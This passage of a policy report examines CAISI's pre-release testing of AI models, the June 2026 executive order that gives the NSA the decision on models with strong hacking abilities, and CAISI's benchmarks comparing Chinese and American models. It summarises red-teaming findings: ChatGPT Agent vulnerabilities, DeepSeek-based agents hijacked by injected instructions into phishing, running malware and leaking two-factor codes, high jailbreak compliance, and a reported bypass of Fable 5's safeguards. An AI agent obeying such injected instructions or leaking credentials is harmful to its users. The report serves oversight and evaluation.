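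NIST concluded that o1 performed about as well as the older models, apart from the additional cryptography challenges. The institutes warned against reading the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release", even though similar performance could reasonably support an argument that releasing o1 would add little risk. They wrote that judging a risk also requires information that the tests did not collect, such as how criminals actually use models.

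The tests probably understated o1's abilities, because the institutes had limited time, tried few agent designs, and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. On the other hand, the version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. A person misusing the released model would have had to get past those protections, and the tests did not measure how hard that would be.

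Specialists also read the transcripts of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. The other agencies probably contribute most here, because a competition puzzle that a model solves may have no counterpart in a real network, and people who defend or break into such networks are best placed to know.

CAISI has not published a threshold, a level of performance at which it would tell a company or the White House that a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, made a similar criticism of the May 2026 agreements. He wrote that capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them, and that CAISI should "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". Cybersecurity Dive, which quoted him, also reported that CAISI's testing standards were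 unclear.

Publishing a threshold carries a risk that Lynch's comment doesn't address. A detailed account of which biological skills worry the government would show a potential attacker where to look. But CAISI could name the general kinds of harm and the measures it uses without publishing its test questions, much as the British institute described its skill levels but kept most of its hacking tasks private.

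CAISI has reported some newer results for American models as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. In its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI put American and Chinese models on one scale of hacking ability, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about ten times in eleven. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results show where publicly released American models stood relative to each other, but not what CAISI found when it tested a model before release or what it advised the company to do.

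### The security work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The tests of o1 measured capabilities. The main public evidence that CAISI also tests protections comes from September 2025. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and the British institute, OpenAI's being *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). On 25 September, NIST published a notice about the work.

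Testers looked for security flaws in products and for weaknesses in safeguards against misuse, including OpenAI's protections against help with biological weapons. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025) reported that testing had revealed new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. eWeek reported that testers also tried to get around Anthropic's protections, and that their findings led the company to change its defenses.

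A security flaw in an agent mainly endangers its user, whose accounts and files the agent can reach, while a weak safeguard mainly endangers third parties, because the user is the one trying to do harm.

LLMBase described OpenAI's fixes as rapid. NIST gave no dates or number of flaws, writing only that the companies had described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". UK AISI likewise said that the companies' posts explained how the institutes and the companies find and repair vulnerabilities. The evidence of how well the companies responded therefore comes mainly from the companies themselves, which have an interest in looking good. However, two governments endorsed the posts and would have had little reason to do so if the fixes had not been made.

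This is still better evidence than the count of 40 evaluations because it identifies the companies, at least one product and a change that followed from the testing. It shows that the whole process, from access to repair, has worked at least once.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the collaboration as something the Action Plan had asked for, saying that President Trump had tasked CAISI with working with leading developers "to actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". This is only partly convincing, because the closest recommendation in the Plan concerns threats to the developers themselves, such as hackers and insiders, whereas fixing a flaw in ChatGPT Agent makes the product safer for customers. The work fits more naturally under the task of evaluating frontier models in partnership with their developers, or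 under Lutnick's instruction to help improve the security of AI systems.

Another reason not to give the Plan all the credit is that the work began before it. NIST said in the same notice that CAISI had been assisting developers in this area for a year, and Anthropic dated the collaboration to the past year. That puts the start in about September 2024, under the Biden administration and just after the companies signed their memoranda. The Plan gave the work a new justification and perhaps some political protection.

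### Who sets the terms

Critics of voluntary testing object that the company being tested decides too much, probably including what to hand over and when. In September 2026, according to eWeek, Anthropic did not let the British institute test its newest model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although the two had worked together for about two years. The institute would get the model later, when its findings could less easily change the safeguards. Anthropic may have had security reasons, since only selected American organizations had access to Mythos 5.1 at the time. But the case shows that even a cooperative developer can refuse testing before release, and the British government could apparently do nothing about it.

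Several researchers see this as a weakness in AI oversight generally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers at many universities and institutes, says that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety and security claims, and that consumer products, corporate accounts and food get more rigorous outside scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI also tests models and is neither a developer nor a vendor chosen by one. But when CAISI keeps its results private, the description is close to accurate for the public.

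The argument for voluntary agreements is that, without them, CAISI would currently have to wait for a model's launch and then test the product with its filters on. The agreements also help the companies. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton argued that companies cannot carry out national-security evaluations alone because these need government expertise. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place in government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis".

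OpenAI wants the center to be stronger still. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, since no state can match its expertise, resources and access. A skeptic would point out that OpenAI wants federal rules partly to have one national regime, and that it is easy to support a tester with no power to stop a release. Schwartz raised a similar worry in 2024 in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, where he thought outside testing could make AI tools more trustworthy but OpenAI's lobbying for favorable rules could defeat the purpose.

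Although the agreements are voluntary, the companies are also under pressure to sign them. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the new agreements were "political insurance" for businesses buying AI, because a supplier out of favor with the government is a risky choice. If customers think this way, a developer that refuses to sign could lose sales. But taking part in CAISI's testing did not prevent the Defense Department from designating Anthropic a security risk in March 2026.

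Both sides can be right because they are comparing voluntary testing with different alternatives. It is clearly better than no access, and the 2025 repairs are evidence of that, but it isn't necessarily better than a legal duty to submit models. A law could guarantee access, but it might reduce the openness that made the work with Anthropic useful.

Early evidence suggests that companies seldom respond publicly to specific findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other evaluators. It judged 179 findings to be significant risks and found no specific public response from the company, such as a new safeguard attributed to the finding, for 154 of them (86 percent). It identified policy uptake for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case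 involved binding action.

The study covers evaluators of all kinds, most of whom had no agreement like CAISI's, and it could count only public responses. A company that quietly fixed a flaw after a call from CAISI would look the same as one that ignored the call. CAISI's record might be much better than the average, but the published evidence is too limited to show that. Companies could help by publishing more posts like those of September 2025, which described flaws and repairs after the fact, when publication was less likely to help an attacker.

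## How did the June 2026 executive order change CAISI's part in pre-release testing?

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order created a second process for the government to examine models before release. This process covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, makes the main decision rather than CAISI.

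The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, and Mondaq (2026) describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who feared regulation. Trump also called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

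### The process in the order's own terms

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a framework for companies and a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold a model must cross to count as a "covered frontier model". The White House published neither the threshold nor a description of the test's tasks, so outsiders cannot tell from the order whether a particular model qualifies.

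Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, and the two can work together to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. A trusted partner might be an electricity company that uses the model to find security flaws in its own network before attackers have a model as capable.

The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Press summaries often count the 30 days back from the public launch, which may come weeks later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that allowed three days of testing would still comply with the order.

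The final clause of Section 3 bars any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Even if the NSA concludes that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, the order gives nobody the power to stop its release. Just Security argued that Trump gave up little by including this limit, because he could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without authority from Congress.

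### Which agencies design the process and which only advise

The order names six senior officials, most of them acting through the head of a smaller agency or office.

| Official | Designing the benchmark, threshold and framework | Deciding that a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Designs | No named part |
| Defense Secretary, through the NSA's director | Designs | The NSA's director decides |
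| Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Designs | That agency's director advises |
| White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director | Advises | The National Cyber Director advises |
| The President's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
| Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST | Advises | No named part |

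The order's text requires the three designing departments to consult NIST on both the benchmark and the framework, but makes NIST responsible for neither. Published summaries disagree about NIST's role. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) listed it with the Treasury and the NSA among the agencies that the order directs to act. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put NIST among the framework's developers in its list of tasks, but among the consulted agencies later in the same brief.

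The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director could pass on CAISI's advice, and the designers may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to consult CAISI, which has the government's most experienced civilian testers of frontier models.

One sentence about the NSA is ambiguous. After telling the agencies to "determine the threshold", the White House assigned "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes this to mean that the director makes the final decision on whether a given model meets the threshold, and the table follows that reading because it fits the rest of the section. But the wording could also mean that the director makes the final decision on where the threshold is set.

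### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer with a CAISI agreement finishes training a model on 10 August. It wants to release the model to forty trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Its own tests suggest that the model can break into well-defended networks, so it asks the government whether the order covers the model. The order does not specify which office should answer. It could be CAISI, which Lutnick made the industry's main contact, but the NSA seems more likely.

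The model then takes the classified benchmark. CAISI's staff may have advised on its design through NIST, but they have no assigned part in running it. Suppose the NSA's director decides on 28 August that the model is covered, after consulting the officials in the table's last column. None of them is from the Commerce Department, so CAISI has no part in this step either.

The government can have access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners get the model. The order grants that access to "the Federal Government" without naming an agency. CAISI could help test the model and choose the forty partners if the framework gives it those roles. If the testers found something alarming on 25 September, they could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse under the order.

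CAISI might have been testing the same model since August under its own agreement, perhaps to see whether it could help someone make a toxin. The order does not cancel or limit that agreement. If the NSA's director had decided that the model fell below the threshold, the agreement would have been the only arrangement left for testing it before release.

### What remains with CAISI

The order made the NSA responsible for the formal judgment about cyber risk for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. It did not amend Lutnick's list of functions or the Action Plan, under which CAISI was to lead testing of frontier models for both cyber and weapons risks.

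The weapons risks remain with CAISI because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The new process would not cover a model that could give expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI can keep running its own cyber tests, testing models after release and assessing foreign models. Open-weight models are also outside the new process, as the White House told leading developers in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

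It is less clear whether the government now has two sets of testers doing the same cyber work. In June, some officials thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. CAISI was still evaluating models internally, the report said, but officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also reportedly wanted CAISI's May announcement removed until the order was complete, which would explain why it disappeared. The sources were anonymous, but their account suggests that the White House saw the agreements and the order as overlapping.

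In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the center as sidelined but also noted reports that it would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Both could be true if CAISI's staff do much of the technical work and officials elsewhere make the decisions.

Congress could shrink CAISI's role further. A bill Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would have the NSA review models for chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as cyber risks, MeriTalk reported. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

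### How voluntary the process is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could also use export controls to take a model off the market. On 12 June its Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) traces the bureau's decision to reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it for cybersecurity tasks it should have refused.

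CAISI is part of the same department but had little influence on the decision. Transformer reported that the center's head, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seemed to have tested it days before the shutdown.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argued that these steps together made the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

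The critics are right about the pressure on developers but less precise about its source. The government used export controls, a separate legal power, against Anthropic, so the shutdown did not depend on the order. Even so, a developer deciding whether to submit a model might cooperate with the NSA mainly to avoid the same treatment. That could also affect CAISI. The Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing information with the center if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

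### The framework after August

The agencies met the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

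Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was discussing the testing program with developers. He did not confirm that the program was running or that any company had handed over an unreleased model.

On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". He also spoke of engaging closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". This may mean that CAISI took part in the review, though he could have been referring to CAISI's separate agreement with OpenAI.

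Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the public still had not seen the framework. He said it was unknown which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter to Britain, whose institute has long tested American models. On coverage, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would include only American developers' top products, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

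### Arguments about giving the NSA the decision

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes the most detailed criticism of the order's design. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. If the NSA's benchmark left out an important kind of attack, for example, the NSA would then clear models that were good at that kind of attack. She also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that the government turned down could not show that the decision was unfair.

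Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

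The proposal would address companies' conflicts of interest better than the government's. Several of these centers work for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, and might hesitate to tell a sponsor that its benchmark was poor. Liu also slightly overstates the NSA's control, since the Treasury and Homeland Security share in designing the benchmark. But she is right that every designer belongs to the executive branch and that outsiders cannot check the result.

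Supporters see the order as a way to get strong models into defenders' hands quickly. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center* quotes Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, calling AI systems the most powerful tools available for hardening the country's cyber infrastructure. In MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, the National Cyber Director said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that would slow innovation. For defenders, the early access given to trusted partners may matter as much as the testing, because an electricity company, for example, can use the time to repair its systems.

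There are also arguments for secrecy. Tech Policy Press, although critical of the order, grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Semafor's columnist argued that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist added that few people expect any agency to certify a model as "safe".

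These arguments justify hiding the test questions and scores, but they do not explain why the White House also withheld the procedure, including which agencies take part and how the government picks partners. Those facts would be of little use to a hacker, and publishing them would have shown whether CAISI has a role.

The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead the evaluations and the export-control bureau to restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. It argues that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than a classified benchmark. This advantage would be larger if the public could read the agreements and CAISI still published its assessments. The written finding is the proposal's better feature because a company could contest it.

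### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

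- the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for attempts to hack into other systems;
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems;
- outside auditors assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audit reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

CAISI has no role in any of the four layers. The Accord leaves monitoring to the companies, even for the biological and chemical risks that the June order had left with CAISI. A company can still submit its models to CAISI or the NSA, but it doesn't have to in order to keep its promises. Each company also hires its own outside auditors, so they lack the financial independence that Liu wants.

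The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It could gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign.

In early December, the six companies agreed with officials to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aimed to hold the first board committee meetings by the end of January. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention government testing.

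## What did CAISI find when it compared Chinese models with American ones?

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about American ones because it can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. From September 2025 to July 2026, it released five evaluations of Chinese models, which touch on every part of the Action Plan's task on adversaries' systems except backdoors.

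### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first evaluation was the broadest. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built the others with universities and other federal agencies.

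Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals*, reported that CAISI's staff ran downloaded copies of the models instead of sending questions to DeepSeek's own service. Ticong described all the models this way, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers don't release the parameters.

In December, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for most of these models and for Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

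| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
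| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, was furthest behind the American models in hacking and software work. GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as V3.1 on Cybench, a set of challenges the government had earlier given to o1. The differences in general knowledge were small, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

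The result depends largely on which American model is compared. Of the three in the table, only gpt-oss is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's V3.1 beat it on every benchmark except the two hacking tests. NIST's headline that DeepSeek lagged was therefore true of the best American models but mostly not of gpt-oss, the only one a company could run on its own computers.

CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek's V3.1 with that of GPT-5-mini, an American model that performed about as well. GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but Ticong reported that its models needed extra passes to finish the work, which used up much of the saving.

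DeepSeek's models did much worse on the security tests. CAISI built agents on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, and exposed them to malicious instructions. The agents were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

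A ratio of 12 could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, which would call for different precautions. In one of the hijacking tests, according to Ticong, R1 tried to pass on a user's two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for American models. At those rates, a company's agent that met 200 such attacks in a year would try to give away the codes 74 times if it ran on R1 and 8 times if it ran on a typical American model. The company would need other protections even with the American model.

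The same is true of the jailbreak figures. R1-0528 would answer 94 out of 100 malicious requests, and the American models would answer 8. If each request to an American model had an independent 8 percent chance of being answered, someone who made twelve would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹²) of getting at least one answer.

CAISI measured adoption mainly by downloads, and found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. In October, Ticong put the rise at more than 1,000 percent. NIST updated its page on 20 November, which may explain the difference. Ticong also reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model CAISI used as a baseline received in its first month.

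Downloads are a rough measure of use because one copy can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Growth measured from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, also starts from a low base.

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hacking and security results support some of this, but the knowledge scores don't show dominance. The evaluation covered only one Chinese company, but South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) presented the findings as applying to Chinese models generally.

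### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

CAISI next evaluated a model from a second company, Moonshot AI, which had released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored about seven points higher than V3.1 on each mathematics test and did no better on Cybench. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4 remained ahead on hacking and software tasks. CAISI also found heavy censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese-language answers.

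Few people were using the model. Its first-month downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were a tenth of DeepSeek R1's and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's. The comparisons imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, so an American open-weight model could still attract more users at launch than the Chinese model that had unsettled stock markets.

### Three evaluations in 2026

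DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May. It found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. The table combines results from the two reports, rounded to whole percentages.

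| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
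| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both could be right about the tests they used. In the table, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks, but on the last six it is either ahead or at most five points behind.

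One likely reason is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data and raise its score. V4 Pro did badly on the two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI regards as uncontaminated: PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2. But it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a public hacking platform, so contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro's score on that benchmark is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

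V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessor. CAISI compared it only with GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more.

The range is wide partly because the two companies price input differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but about a fifth as much for input its servers had already stored, so V4 Pro's relative cost is lower on tasks that reread the same material many times. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, but customers also pay for failed attempts, so the comparison may understate the relative cost of whichever model fails more often.

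This result also matters for CAISI's credibility. Lutnick had celebrated the finding that DeepSeek cost more, and seven months later the center published a mostly opposite result.

GLM-5.2 also did better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It held out longer than other open-weight models against new attacks generated by CAISI's software, though not as long as the closed American models. The weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 is therefore not common to all Chinese models.

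GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result doesn't show how much an attacker would learn.

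CAISI carried out the last of the five evaluations jointly with UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, where a model earns credit for each step toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. A week earlier CAISI had published a score of 21 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points shouldn't be given much weight. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

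The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that their network had no defenders, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that they had built in a way to complete the attack.

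### How many months behind?

CAISI estimates the lag using item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has a 50% chance when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, gives each field of testing equal weight, and reports ability on its 400-point scale.

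V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI then converts the gap to months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level.

The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on chance. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by about half a month. Replacing CAISI's benchmarks with DeepSeek's shortens the lag from eight months to about two.

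A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in hacking. Based on the release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

| Source of estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
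| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The British figure is the most useful check on CAISI's hacking estimate, because UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports UK AISI's estimate and adds that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and from the research group Epoch AI. All of these estimates put Chinese models behind American ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the longest, as one would expect from a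 test suite that gives more weight to private benchmarks.

It is less certain whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's May report to mean that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later implied a shorter lag. By late 2026 the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware put it at up to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American developers had made distillation (training one model on the answers of another) harder. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in one ranking within about two months, as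 American companies released newer models.

Knowing exactly how many months Chinese models trail American ones might not settle the debate in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She notes that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year while people kept describing China as catching up.

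### What the comparisons leave out

In 2026 CAISI measured the American models' hacking ability with their separate filters switched off, and their security and refusals with the filters on. It tested the Chinese models without added filters in both cases, which is defensible because someone who downloads a model doesn't get any filters with it.

The security tests therefore compare a finished American product with a bare Chinese model. That is the right comparison for a small firm that downloads GLM-5.2 and uses it unchanged. A bank that added its own filters would probably get better results than CAISI did, though the published reports don't show how much better.

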